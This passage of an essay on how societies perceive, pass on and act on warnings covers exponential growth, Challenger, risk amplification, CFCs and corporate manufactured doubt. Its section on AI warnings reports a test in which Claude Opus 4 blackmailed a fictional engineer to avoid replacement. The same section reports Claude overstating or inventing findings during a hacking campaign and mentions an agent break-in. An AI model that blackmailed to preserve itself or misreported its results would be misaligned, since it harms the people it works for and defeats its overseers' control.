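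A person who expects doubling can also be badly wrong. If the doubling time is really six months, the horizon after two years will be 32 hours, not 128. The doubling may also stop. Most exponential growth eventually levels off, as an epidemic does when it runs out of people to infect, so expecting growth to slow down may serve people well in ordinary life. The researchers counted this expectation as an error in the experiments because they had specified the growth rate. Nobody can specify the rate for AI, and two readings four months apart are not enough to show whether the growth is exponential.

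The table also covers only what models can do. A person could predict the time horizon correctly and still not know whether a model that can work alone for three weeks is dangerous.

### How the unusual becomes normal

People also judge the present against what they are used to, and what they are used to changes. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) studied how quickly this happens with the weather. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, counted those that mentioned the weather in each county and week, and compared the counts with local temperatures going back to 1981.

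People posted more about weather that was unusual for the place and time of year, but if the same unusual temperatures kept coming back, the extra posts faded within about five years. This pattern is consistent with people comparing the weather with what they experienced two to eight years earlier, especially two to four. Judged by this moving standard, the typical year in a projection of severe warming over the 21st century would feel only slightly warmer than normal, and about a quarter of years would feel cooler.

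People had apparently stopped finding extreme weather surprising without suffering from it any less. They might instead have stopped remarking on it because they had adapted, with better heating for instance, so Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that didn't mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made these posts more negative, even after five to ten years of exposure. This is good evidence of habituation, although posting is only a rough measure of noticing, since someone who no longer posts about the heat may still vote for a party that promises to do something about it.

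Habituation hides a change only when people's expectations shift about as fast as the thing itself, so findings about how people get used to the weather over years don't apply directly to AI. If an ability doubles every four months, it grows 512-fold in three years, and a person who compares today's models with those of three years ago should be astonished. Chatbot users may well adjust their expectations in weeks instead of years, but a study of the weather isn't evidence that they do.

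### Normalization of deviance

Organisations that watch a hazard closely can also get used to it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in her 1996 book on the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings, in the joints of the booster rockets, had failed to hold back hot gas. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had reason to fear the cold both the night before the launch and that morning, when the temperature was well below anything they had data for.

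 They advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F (2°C).

Vaughan had been looking for a case of misconduct, and the official report seemed to provide one. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she expected to find "amoral, calculating managers" who had knowingly gambled. The original records convinced her otherwise. NASA had consistently followed a clear procedure for making decisions. Engineers could examine the seals only after a flight, so each time they found damage, they looked for the cause, fixed it and flew again. Because the shuttle kept returning safely, they came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk.

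In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan describes how NASA "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk". The design allowed for no O-ring erosion, but when the first O-ring eroded, a second had always stopped the gas. NASA therefore waived its own requirements for the seals and kept flying while engineers worked on the problem without much urgency. By then, people were comparing each flight's damage with the damage on earlier flights rather than with the design standard.

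The physicist Richard Feynman attacked this reasoning in an appendix to the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. The erosion was a sign that the seals were not working as designed, and nobody fully understood why, so a safe return did not show that the next flight would be safe. He compared relying on past safe returns to playing Russian roulette. Before Challenger's last flight, 24 shuttle missions had returned safely, but that record is compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with losing as many as one shuttle in every nine.

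In 2003 a piece of foam broke off the fuel tank of another shuttle, *Columbia*, and damaged its wing, and seven more people died. Foam had come loose on earlier flights. Vaughan recounts that a few days after the accident, the programme's manager held up a large piece of foam and doubted that foam had caused the accident, explaining that "we were comfortable with it".

Vaughan's account is more persuasive than one chosen to illustrate a theory, because she changed her mind after reading the records. But both cases ended in accidents, and engineers everywhere accept small departures from a design, often correctly and without disaster. An AI developer could drift as NASA did if it found an agent ignoring instructions in tests, saw no harm result, and began to treat that amount of disobedience as normal. Detecting this drift would require comparing the developer's current limits with the ones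 it wrote down at the start.

### Optimism and dread

People may accept that a danger is real and still think it will happen to somebody else. In a 1980 study, the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 American students to compare their own chances of experiencing 42 events, such as owning a home or having a heart attack, with those of their classmates. On average, they thought good things were more likely to happen to them and bad things less likely. Weinstein called this unrealistic optimism, also known as optimistic bias.

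Some optimistic bias may be a statistical illusion, as Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued in 2011. If 5 people in 100 carry a gene for a rare disease and everyone knows who they are, the other 95 are right to say that their risk is below average. Optimistic bias explains less about societies than about individuals. It could lead a translator to believe that AI will take other translators' jobs but not hers. It is much less relevant to a danger that everyone shares, such as a man-made epidemic, because there is no safer group to belong to.

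Paul Slovic's research on perceived risk, by contrast, suggests that people can see a technology as riskier because it is new. He and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of activities and technologies, and found that two factors largely explained the ratings. One was dread, which was high for hazards that seemed uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. The other was unfamiliarity, which was high for hazards that were new, invisible, slow to take effect or poorly understood by science. In a comparison Slovic published in 1987, members of the League of Women Voters and college students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. The experts considered X-rays much riskier than either group did.

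The experts' rankings followed the number of deaths per year fairly closely. Slovic did not dismiss other people's rankings, because people may reasonably care whether a risk is voluntary, who bears it and how bad the worst case would be. Even so, his findings complicate the claim that societies overlook new dangers. They predict that people will often worry too much, at least by the standard of deaths, about a technology that is strange and frightening, and too little about one they have at home, such as asbestos when it was an ordinary building material. People could make either mistake about AI, since the same company may sell a chatbot that helps with homework and warn that its successors could cause a catastrophe.

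### Forecasts of AI that went wrong

If people generally underestimate fast change, forecasts of AI should mostly have predicted slower progress than occurred. The best evidence that they did comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran in 2022 for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. The experts had given this an 8.6 per cent chance of happening by then, and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Both groups also underestimated how well AI would do on several standard tests.

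Exponential growth bias may have contributed, but the tournament is weak evidence of it. The forecasters had calculators and plenty of time, and a test score can't keep doubling because it stops at 100 per cent. The questions were closely related, so a single surprise about AI could make many answers wrong. The same forecasters also overestimated how fast other technologies would progress, including how quickly clean hydrogen would get cheaper and how quickly machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air would spread.

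Other forecasts of AI progress were much too fast. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. He later said he had been speaking only about reading images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI overtaking the best human programmers in early 2027. In November 2025 its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, said progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and he now expected the decisive advances around 2030.

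A list of famous mistakes has the same fault as a list of disasters, because people remember the forecasts that failed spectacularly. The tournament is better evidence, since the institute recorded everyone's predictions before anyone knew the answers. It suggests that well-informed people underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests in the early 2020s, but it doesn't show that they always do. The enthusiasts' mistakes suggest that it is easier to predict an ability than to predict when people will be able to rely on it at work.

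### From the laboratory to a society

The experiments on exponential growth are convincing evidence of how individuals judge it. Researchers have repeated the basic result for almost fifty years, with pollution, savings and disease, and they know the correct answers because they chose the numbers. But participants usually answer alone, by intuition. A government has statisticians and spreadsheets, so most citizens don't need to be able to calculate exponential growth as long as someone in the health ministry can.

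Intuition still matters when the person who has calculated the growth needs someone else's agreement. A minister may distrust a projection that feels absurd, and voters may resent a lockdown when there are only a few hundred cases. Lammers and colleagues found some evidence for this link, since people who made better estimates also became more willing to accept restrictions. But an online survey can't measure how much of a real government's delay came from misjudging the growth, and how much came from the drawbacks of acting or doubts about the data.

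Researchers could look for this bias in the records of actual decisions. If officials postponed action because their recorded forecast was far too low, the bias would be a plausible cause of the delay. If they postponed action despite a roughly accurate forecast, a better one would not have prevented the delay.

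## How warnings are passed on, weakened or exaggerated

An accurate forecast helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it, and it usually gets there through other people. A scientist tells an agency, the agency tells reporters, and their readers tell their neighbours. Each leaves something out and adds something. A minister at the end of this chain may hear that a catastrophe is certain when the scientist said only that it was possible, or may hear nothing.

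### How a signal becomes a public response

In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Kasperson, Renn and colleagues set out to explain why the public is alarmed by some hazards that experts consider minor, but hardly bothered by others that kill many people. They call it amplification when the public response to a hazard grows stronger as news of it passes through people and institutions, and attenuation when the response grows weaker.

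The process starts with an event, such as an accident, a discovery, a leak or a routine report. Information about the event then passes through "amplification stations", which include the scientists who assess the risk, government agencies, news media, campaign groups, and friends and colleagues. Each station takes in only some of the information, interprets it, judges how much it matters and passes on a new message. The message can therefore change twice at every station, once when somebody interprets it and again when they retell it.

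The filtering can begin with the first assessment. In 1984 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assessed ethylene dibromide, a fumigant for soil and grain. It concentrated on food and water because many Americans were worried about chemicals in their food and groundwater, though it knew that leaded petrol also released a significant amount of the chemical into the air. From the start, reporters, politicians and the public heard about tainted food and water but not about the air.

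Kasperson and colleagues argue that several features of information about a hazard can strengthen the public's response. A large volume of coverage has an effect even when the coverage is balanced, because repeated stories draw attention to one danger and away from others. Open disagreement among experts makes people doubt that anyone understands the hazard. Dramatic reports make the hazard memorable, such as those during the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which warned that a hydrogen bubble could blow the head off the reactor within two days. Some words also call up an image, such as "dump" for a waste site.

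People's response to an event depends partly on what it seems to reveal about the future, which Kasperson and colleagues call its signal value. A train crash can kill many people and change little, because people think they understand trains, while a small reactor accident may cause an uproar if people take it as a sign that worse is coming. The radiation released at Three Mile Island was unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident devastated the company that owned the plant and led to stricter rules and stronger opposition to nuclear power.

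The effects can spread to people who had nothing to do with the event. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of its Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacteria, rival cheesemakers in France celebrated at first. Then worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by over 25 per cent, regardless of who had made it. A strong response can also increase the original danger. After the Three Mile Island accident, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdowns and restarts are the riskiest parts of running a reactor.

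The framework describes the route a warning takes, but it doesn't predict which warnings will grow. However, *Social amplification of risk: the media and public response*, an analysis of 128 hazard events, concluded that amplification substantially shaped the events' social and economic effects and varied systematically with the characteristics of the hazard.

### Hazards that draw too little attention

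The claim that societies overlook danger depends on attenuation, the weakening of warnings as they are passed on. Kasperson and colleagues give the examples of smoking, driving without a seat belt, aflatoxins (cancer-causing poisons from mould) in peanut butter, and radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground into houses. They don't think attenuation is always a mistake, since nobody could get through the day while worrying about every risk. But radon causes an estimated 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year in the United States, and it has never caused nearly as much alarm as the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island.

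In "Hidden hazards", their chapter in Mayo and Hollander's *Acceptable evidence* (1991), Roger and Jeanne Kasperson tried to explain why some hazards stay hidden. Some have effects that build up slowly and are scattered across many countries, so there is no single event to report. Others mainly hurt people whom the rest of society seldom sees, such as farm workers who handle pesticides. People may also play down the harm or stress the benefits of something they value, as many Americans do with handguns. Sometimes official assessments leave out a kind of damage, such as a loss of trust, and it grows until somebody notices it.

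The Kaspersons also describe hazards that change institutions and ways of life faster than institutions can adapt, which is close to the strong version of the claim that societies overlook technological danger. However, they reached their explanations by sorting examples, which can't show how often a serious hazard stays hidden. The explanations also overlap. The women who worked with asbestos in 1898 had little influence, and their illness was slow to appear, so either explanation would explain why the inspectors' reports were neglected.

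### The missing benchmark

Saying that people amplified a risk seems to imply that there was a correct amount of concern and that they exceeded it. The sociologist Arie Rip raised this problem in 1988, the year the social amplification of risk framework appeared. The James Hutton Institute's *It was like the Titanic*, a blog post about a cruise ship in trouble off Norway, takes up his objection. Researchers can count how often people mention the Zika virus on Twitter, but they can't use the framework to determine how many mentions are too many. The post's author is calmer about flying than his partner, a statistician who understands the probabilities better than he does. He asks whether she is amplifying the risk or he is attenuating it.

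Kasperson and colleagues anticipated part of this. They explicitly deny that there is a "true" risk that society distorts, because they count lost trust and ruined businesses as real consequences. But they also present their puzzle as being about risks that are minor "as assessed by technical experts", so in practice the experts' estimate becomes the benchmark. Someone can then call a response amplified to imply that it is wrong, without arguing why.

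The criticism of the word is right, but the description of how messages change is still useful. Researchers can show that a newspaper left out the uncertainty in a scientist's estimate without knowing how worried its readers should be. For some hazards, such as asbestos, they can eventually compare the early response with a death toll. For a catastrophe that has never happened, they have only an estimate, and people who disagree about the response usually disagree about the estimate too.

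### Recreancy

People judge the managers of a hazard as well as the hazard. Few people can inspect a reactor or test a vaccine themselves, so most rely on specialists. The American sociologist William Freudenburg used an old word, "recreancy", for the failure of experts or institutions to properly carry out a duty entrusted to them. Recreancy doesn't require bad intentions. It includes a food inspector who tries his best but never learned to use his thermometer, as well as one who takes bribes.

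A strong public reaction to a small accident looks more sensible when the accident involved recreancy. An accident that hurts nobody can still show that an operator ignored its own rules, which is a good reason to expect more accidents. Burns, Slovic and colleagues (1993), in *Incorporating structural models into research on the social amplification of risk*, found that the public's response to such events seemed to depend on whether people blamed incompetent managers and saw the event as a sign of future risk. In an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2012), Roger Kasperson also describes distrust of institutions as an important factor in amplification.

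In *Public Responses to Technological Risks*, Freudenburg and Pastor (1992) doubt that more public education helps, although officials often conclude that it is needed. Nearly five million people saw the US Atomic Energy Commission's exhibits and demonstrations in 1967 alone, but the public later turned against nuclear power. Campaigns to calm people about nuclear waste sites tended to coincide with rising opposition, though officials may have run them where opposition was already growing.

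The experts had also given people some reason for distrust. In 1975 an official study concluded that the average American was less likely to die from a nuclear power plant than from a falling meteorite. The regulator later withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. When a critic compared the study's detailed estimates with operating experience, all the real values fell outside the ranges that were supposed to contain them 90 per cent of the time. People who had distrusted the study without reading it turned out to be partly justified, although they couldn't have worked out how dangerous the reactors were from their low opinion of the regulator.

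### Risk information passed down a chain of people

Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, tested what happens to a balanced account of a risk when people pass it on. They arranged 154 people, mostly in their early twenties, in 14 chains. Half of the chains dealt with nuclear energy, which people tend to dread, and half with food additives, which they dread less. The first person in each chain read four articles, about 1,500 words in all, covering both dangers and benefits, and then wrote a message for the second person. The second person read only that message and wrote a new one for the third, and so on.

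After the fifth person, each chain split into two branches of three people. In one branch, the sixth person received only the fifth person's message. In the other, the sixth person also received the original articles. The researchers counted the positive and negative statements in every message, and people who didn't know the purpose of the study counted them again.

The messages became more negative as people passed them on. Over the whole experiment, 74 per cent of the statements about nuclear energy were negative, compared with 65 per cent of those about food additives. After taking part, participants in both groups rated their topic as more dangerous, by an average of 13 points on a 100-point scale. Those who already knew more about the topic changed their minds less.

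Reintroducing the articles made the messages more accurate but not clearly more balanced. The sixth person distorted 20 per cent of the statements after seeing the articles, compared with 61 per cent without them, and also added far more new statements. But in the nuclear chains, even when the sixth person had read the articles, their message was still much more negative than the first person's and not significantly less negative than without the articles. These readers apparently picked out the bad parts of balanced information, perhaps because they had read the fifth person's message and were looking for similar points.

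Jagiello and Hills call the reintroduction ineffectual, which is slightly stronger than their data support. They had only seven chains on each topic and could easily have missed a moderate effect. They also report that negativity rose faster for the dreaded topic. It rose significantly along the nuclear chains and not along the others, but the difference between the two trends was not significant.

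The experiment is decent evidence that gossip alone can make a risk sound worse. It doesn't explain why warnings weaken, because every participant had to write a message, whereas most people who read about radon outside a laboratory don't write to anyone.

### Chlorofluorocarbons, 1974 to 1987

Some warnings reach the right people without much exaggeration and lead to action. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. Kasperson and colleagues cite reports of ozone depletion as an event with high signal value, because the message was that a new and possibly catastrophic risk had appeared.

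American shoppers began to avoid spray cans before any law required it, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs from most of them. The warning then weakened, because newer calculations suggested that the eventual loss of ozone would be smaller and the product associated with the problem was gone. Meanwhile, companies sold more CFCs for refrigerators, foam and cleaning electronics. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but not to any cuts.

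Two months later Joe Farman and two colleagues published measurements from Antarctica showing that spring ozone above their station had fallen by over 30 per cent, a loss that became known as the ozone hole. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists the Vienna Convention among the results of the discovery, which is unlikely because the convention came first. The discovery did add urgency to the negotiations that followed. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Two weeks later, scientists announced that research flights had firmly tied the hole to chlorine from CFCs.

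Several things helped governments agree to limit CFCs. People could easily switch to a roll-on deodorant, and they were afraid of skin cancer. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest, DuPont, had disputed the need for regulation in the 1970s but supported international limits in 1986. American producers had already lost most of the spray-can market, preferred rules that also bound their foreign competitors, and expected to sell substitutes. The treaty was also easy to tighten, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely.

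All of these were present at once, so we can't tell from this case which of them was necessary. The case does show that governments can act on a danger before the proof is complete, even against an established industry. But they took 13 years, and did very little for about half of that time. They might have waited longer if nobody had found the hole.

### False alarms and technology panics

Some critics make the opposite complaint, that societies listen to too many warnings. Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts for cases in which regulators had supposedly acted against a danger that wasn't real. They found 88 such cases and accepted four as false alarms. A case counted only if it involved actual regulation and scientists later had at least "high confidence" that the suspected danger did not exist.

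About a third of the 88 supposed false alarms turned out to be real dangers. Acid rain was on the list because Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, and others had called it harmless or nearly so. In 1996, a US government programme found that it had damaged high-altitude spruce and fir forests. The evidence on another third was still unsettled. In most of the rest, nobody had regulated anything, critics had looked at only one of several risks, or a precaution had created a new risk.

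The count of four false alarms out of 88 cases depends heavily on how a false alarm is defined. If every unsettled case eventually proved harmless, and regulators had acted in all of them, the number would rise to about 33. Hansen and Tickner counted mobile phones and brain cancer as unsettled, but in 2024 a review commissioned by the World Health Organization found that phones probably don't cause brain cancer, even after ten years or more of use.

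The definition also excludes false alarms that did harm without leading to regulation. The scare linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism doesn't count, because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, although many British parents stopped giving it to their children. A case also doesn't count if public pressure alone made a company act. According to NCEAS, an ecological research centre in California, the EPA had judged that the amount of Alar, a chemical used on apples, was too small to justify a ban. A campaign group then reported that children were especially at risk, and the outcry persuaded the manufacturer to withdraw the chemical.

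In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben finds a repeating pattern in worries about children and new media. She cites an American paediatrician's 1941 report that more than half of the children studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. Parents later had similar fears about television, video games and smartphones. In Orben's account, a new device causes alarm, politicians ask scientists for answers, and the scientists start again almost from nothing instead of building on research into the last device. Before they reach a conclusion, the worry has moved to a newer device.

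Orben's history is a good reason to be suspicious of an alarm that sounds just like the previous four. But past worry about radio doesn't show that smartphones are harmless, and Orben herself complains that research comes too slowly to settle the question. Her cycle also resembles the latency lacuna in asbestos research, where the evidence always concerned conditions that had since changed. There, the lag reassured people, whereas in Orben's cycle it leaves them worried.

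### The victims of precaution

Wildavsky made a more fundamental objection in *Searching for Safety* (1988), which was that precaution also harms people. If a regulator delays a useful drug for three years, the people who die waiting for it don't appear in any list of drug injuries, and their families may never know that it could have saved them. New technology also makes societies richer, and richer societies are generally healthier. Wildavsky thought that people usually discover what is safe by trial and error, and that forbidding trials until safety is guaranteed would stop them from learning. When dangers are hard to predict, he preferred that societies build up the money, knowledge and flexibility to cope with whatever happens.

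Food irradiation, one of the four cases that Hansen and Tickner accepted as false alarms, supports his argument. It kills bacteria in food, but for about twenty years from the late 1960s American regulators approved almost no new uses of it. The US Department of Agriculture later estimated that the benefits of irradiation would be more than twice the costs. Irradiation would presumably have prevented some cases of food poisoning, though no victim can prove that theirs was one of them.

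Trial and error works only if people can survive the errors and notice them soon enough to correct them. That is often true of a new kitchen appliance, but the harm from asbestos took decades to appear. Wildavsky's argument is therefore weakest for mistakes that are hidden or permanent.

A regulator can sometimes avoid having to choose between allowing a product and banning it. Nitrites in bacon can form substances that cause cancer, but they also prevent botulism, a rare and often fatal kind of food poisoning. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture made producers use less nitrite and add a chemical that blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon had no measurable amounts of the harmful substances and was still protected against botulism.

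### When precaution pays

A simple rule helps to weigh the two kinds of mistake. If a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*, and the danger is real with probability *p*, the expected loss from doing nothing is *pL*. The precaution is worth taking if *C* is less than *pL*, which means *p* must be greater than *C*/*L*. For example, a precaution that costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 50 is worth taking if the danger is more than 2 per cent likely. If it would prevent only half of the loss, the threshold doubles to 4 per cent.

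In January 1976 a new swine flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole US population, saying he would rather "gamble on the side of caution". The 1957 flu pandemic had cost the country about $7 billion, or 52 times as much. On those figures, and if the vaccine worked perfectly, the programme was worth the price if the chance of a pandemic like the one in 1957 was above roughly 2 per cent.

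The pandemic never came. About 40 million people had the vaccine, and some developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases and six deaths, and officials had stopped the programme. Vaccination, lawsuits and compensation probably cost about $225 million in total. That raises the threshold to about 3 per cent, before allowing for the people who were hurt. Hansen and Tickner classify the programme as a false alarm but doubt that it was an overreaction, given what scientists knew at the time.

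They do criticise how officials made the decision. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. The committee never properly discussed this, though a few members considered it during a break and decided that distributing the stored vaccine would take too long. The rule can show that a precaution is better than nothing, but not that it is better than a cheaper one.

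Many justified precautions will look foolish. Suppose that a government receives 50 warnings, each with a 4 per cent chance of being right, and spends 1 unit of money on each to prevent a possible loss of 50. On average, two of the dangers are real, so it spends 50 and saves 100. The spending is worthwhile, but newspapers can truthfully report that 48 of the 50 precautions were unnecessary.

A warning can also look false because people heeded it. Before 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting software that stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. Very little went wrong on 1 January, and many people decided that the danger had never existed. The repairs may have prevented failures, but countries that had prepared much less also had few serious problems, which suggests that at least some of the money was wasted. Without those countries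 for comparison, it would be almost impossible to tell whether the repairs had been needed. The damage from CFCs would have been global, so no country could serve as a comparison, but scientists understood the chemistry well enough to simulate a world that kept using them. In the simulation, about two-thirds of the world's ozone had gone by 2065.

False alarms may make people less willing to listen to the next warning. *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing note for people who issue weather and disaster warnings, describes this as a long-held belief. It advises them to state the uncertainty in every warning and to explain afterwards why a false alarm occurred. Forecasters have less to explain after a false alarm if they gave a probability, such as 4 per cent, than if they said only that the event would happen soon.

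The hardest part of using the rule is agreeing on *p*. For a very large loss, the exact figure may matter less than people think, since people who put the danger at 1 per cent or 10 per cent should all accept a precaution that costs a thousandth of the loss. But anyone can justify almost any precaution by imagining a large enough disaster, so the rule depends on good evidence that the probability isn't practically zero.

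### Warnings about AI in 2025 and 2026

Warnings about AI are unusual because some of the most prominent come from the companies that make it. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Reporters already relied heavily on the industry. Researchers at the Reuters Institute in Oxford studied British news coverage of AI in 2018 and found that nearly 60 per cent of articles were about companies' products, plans or announcements, and that a third of the people and organisations cited came from industry.

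The details of a warning can disappear quickly. In May 2025 Anthropic reported a test in which its model Claude Opus 4 acted as an assistant at an invented company. The model read emails revealing that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. Anthropic had designed the test to leave the model little choice except to accept replacement or use blackmail, and it tried blackmail in 84 per cent of the runs. The BBC's headline, "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed", didn't mention that the engineer was fictional, though the article did.

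Another warning became stronger as people passed it on. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that hackers, who it believed worked for the Chinese state, had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. It claimed the AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, but also said Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, responded that AI was going to "destroy us" unless regulation became a national priority. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told him he was "being played" by people who wanted regulation to shut out freely available models.

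Some critics fear that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harms that AI is already doing, such as discrimination and misinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Headlines about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more in any case. That is good evidence against the distraction argument as it applies to readers, though a newspaper still has only one front page. (What the wider public knows and fears about AI is a separate matter.)

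The companies' motives are now as controversial as the warnings. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening people to get rules that would hurt smaller competitors. Trump himself has used the word "hoax", and others regard the warnings as marketing, because saying that a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful.

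Calling the warnings a hoax implies that the companies know the danger isn't real, but calling them marketing doesn't, because a company can believe its own warning and also profit from it. A warning made for cynical reasons can still be true. The critics have interests too. When LeCun made his complaint, Meta was giving away its models and would have lost from rules against doing so. Kasperson and colleagues point out that people discount a reassuring press release from the nuclear industry because they doubt its impartiality. Many people discount alarming statements about AI for a similar reason.

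Readers can reduce the problem by looking for people who gain less from the warning. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how it would affect the company, and he has continued to do so. His independence makes a hoax less plausible, though his estimate of the danger could still be wrong. An actual incident is harder to dismiss as advertising, especially when it has a victim outside the company. After the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, for example, Hugging Face could check its own records for traces.

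## What companies know and do not tell

AI developers warn the public about their own products more loudly than most industries have. More often, companies have kept what they knew about a danger to themselves or deliberately avoided finding out.

### Why silence can pay

A manufacturer is often the first to learn of a danger because it tests the product, employs the people most exposed and receives the complaints. In *Why did business not react with precaution to early warnings?*, Le Menestrel and Rode reviewed cases from both *Late lessons* volumes to find out why companies ignored warnings, and found that in virtually every case the company expected to make more money by carrying on.

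A company that cares only about profit ignores harm to other people unless the harm will cost it money through lawsuits, regulation or lost customers. Suppose a product earns its maker $10 million a year and does $50 million of harm to other people each year, and courts will eventually make the maker pay for a tenth of that harm. The maker still gains $5 million a year, and the victims lose $45 million even after compensation. If the maker announced the danger, it would lose sales at once and give the victims evidence to use in court.

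Latency further reduces the maker's share. Mesothelioma takes about 40 years to appear, and at 5 per cent interest, $142 million set aside today grows to $1 billion in that time. The managers who chose to carry on will have retired by then, and the company may be unable to pay. Manville, a large American asbestos manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 to deal with the claims against it.

Le Menestrel and Rode cite research suggesting that people reward a company for disclosing bad news only under very limited conditions. Customers also can't punish a company for hiding a danger they have never heard of.

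Managers may not realise that they are hiding anything. People tend to interpret ambiguous evidence in their own favour, and early warnings are usually ambiguous. A president of Manville said that its managers had been "unwilling or unable to believe" in the long-term consequences of hazards they knew about. He had an obvious reason to prefer this explanation to the alternative, that they had believed the warnings and ignored them. But if he was right, a law against lying would not have helped much, because the managers had deceived themselves.

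### From not looking to lobbying

A company that never tests for a danger can truthfully say it has no evidence of one. In several cases that Le Menestrel and Rode reviewed, companies exploited people's tendency to take such a statement as evidence that the product was safe.

A company that tests its product and finds a problem can leave the result unpublished. Regulators depend heavily on what companies tell them about their own products. Even where the law requires disclosure, the company usually decides whether a finding is serious enough to report.

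Companies can also pay for research that is likely to favour them. The best evidence comes from Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers that compared industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials. Industry-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 out of 100 industry-funded studies would.

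Sloppy methods don't seem to explain the difference. On the usual measures of quality, industry-funded studies did as well as the others, and they were better at keeping participants and doctors from knowing who had received the treatment. The bias could come from the choice of question, from comparing the product with a weak rival, or from publishing only the good results. Some of the difference may not reflect bias, since a company has little reason to pay for a large trial of a drug it expects to fail. On side effects, which are more relevant to hidden dangers, the Cochrane review is inconclusive. Only four papers compared side effect results by funding source, and the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93.

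Later and broader evidence supports the same conclusion. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92.1 per cent of trials funded only by industry, compared with 80.1 per cent of those with mixed funding. Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, describes an analysis of 206 publications about milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable result were four to eight times higher when the drinks industry had paid for the study. None of the 16 experiments funded only by the industry had an unfavourable result, compared with 7 of the 19 others.

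When damaging research comes out anyway, a company can dispute that its product caused the harm. Manufactured doubt is an interested party's effort to make evidence of harm look less settled than it is, and the tobacco industry is its best-known source. In January 1954, shortly after experiments had shown that cigarette tar caused cancer in mice, American tobacco companies published a "Frank Statement" in more than 400 newspapers. They told readers that scientists did not regard such experiments as conclusive, and they promised money for research. An executive at the cigarette company Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product". A Minnesota lawsuit in the 1990s made public millions of pages of documents showing how much the companies had known about nicotine while they encouraged this doubt. Le Menestrel and Rode add that the industry financed new institutions to study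 second-hand smoke to "keep the debate alive". It also published the proceedings of its own symposia, which others cited like ordinary research although the proceedings were typically not peer-reviewed.

Other industries did much the same. In the 1960s Monsanto argued that it would take extensive worldwide research to confirm or deny the first findings against PCBs. In the late 1990s, when no doubt remained that the legal limit on beryllium dust failed to protect workers, the manufacturer Brush Wellman held a conference that called for more research before anyone set a new one. These requests worked because it is usually reasonable to want more research. No study removes all uncertainty, so anyone who insists on certainty can always ask for another, and outsiders can rarely tell whether the person asking is sincere.

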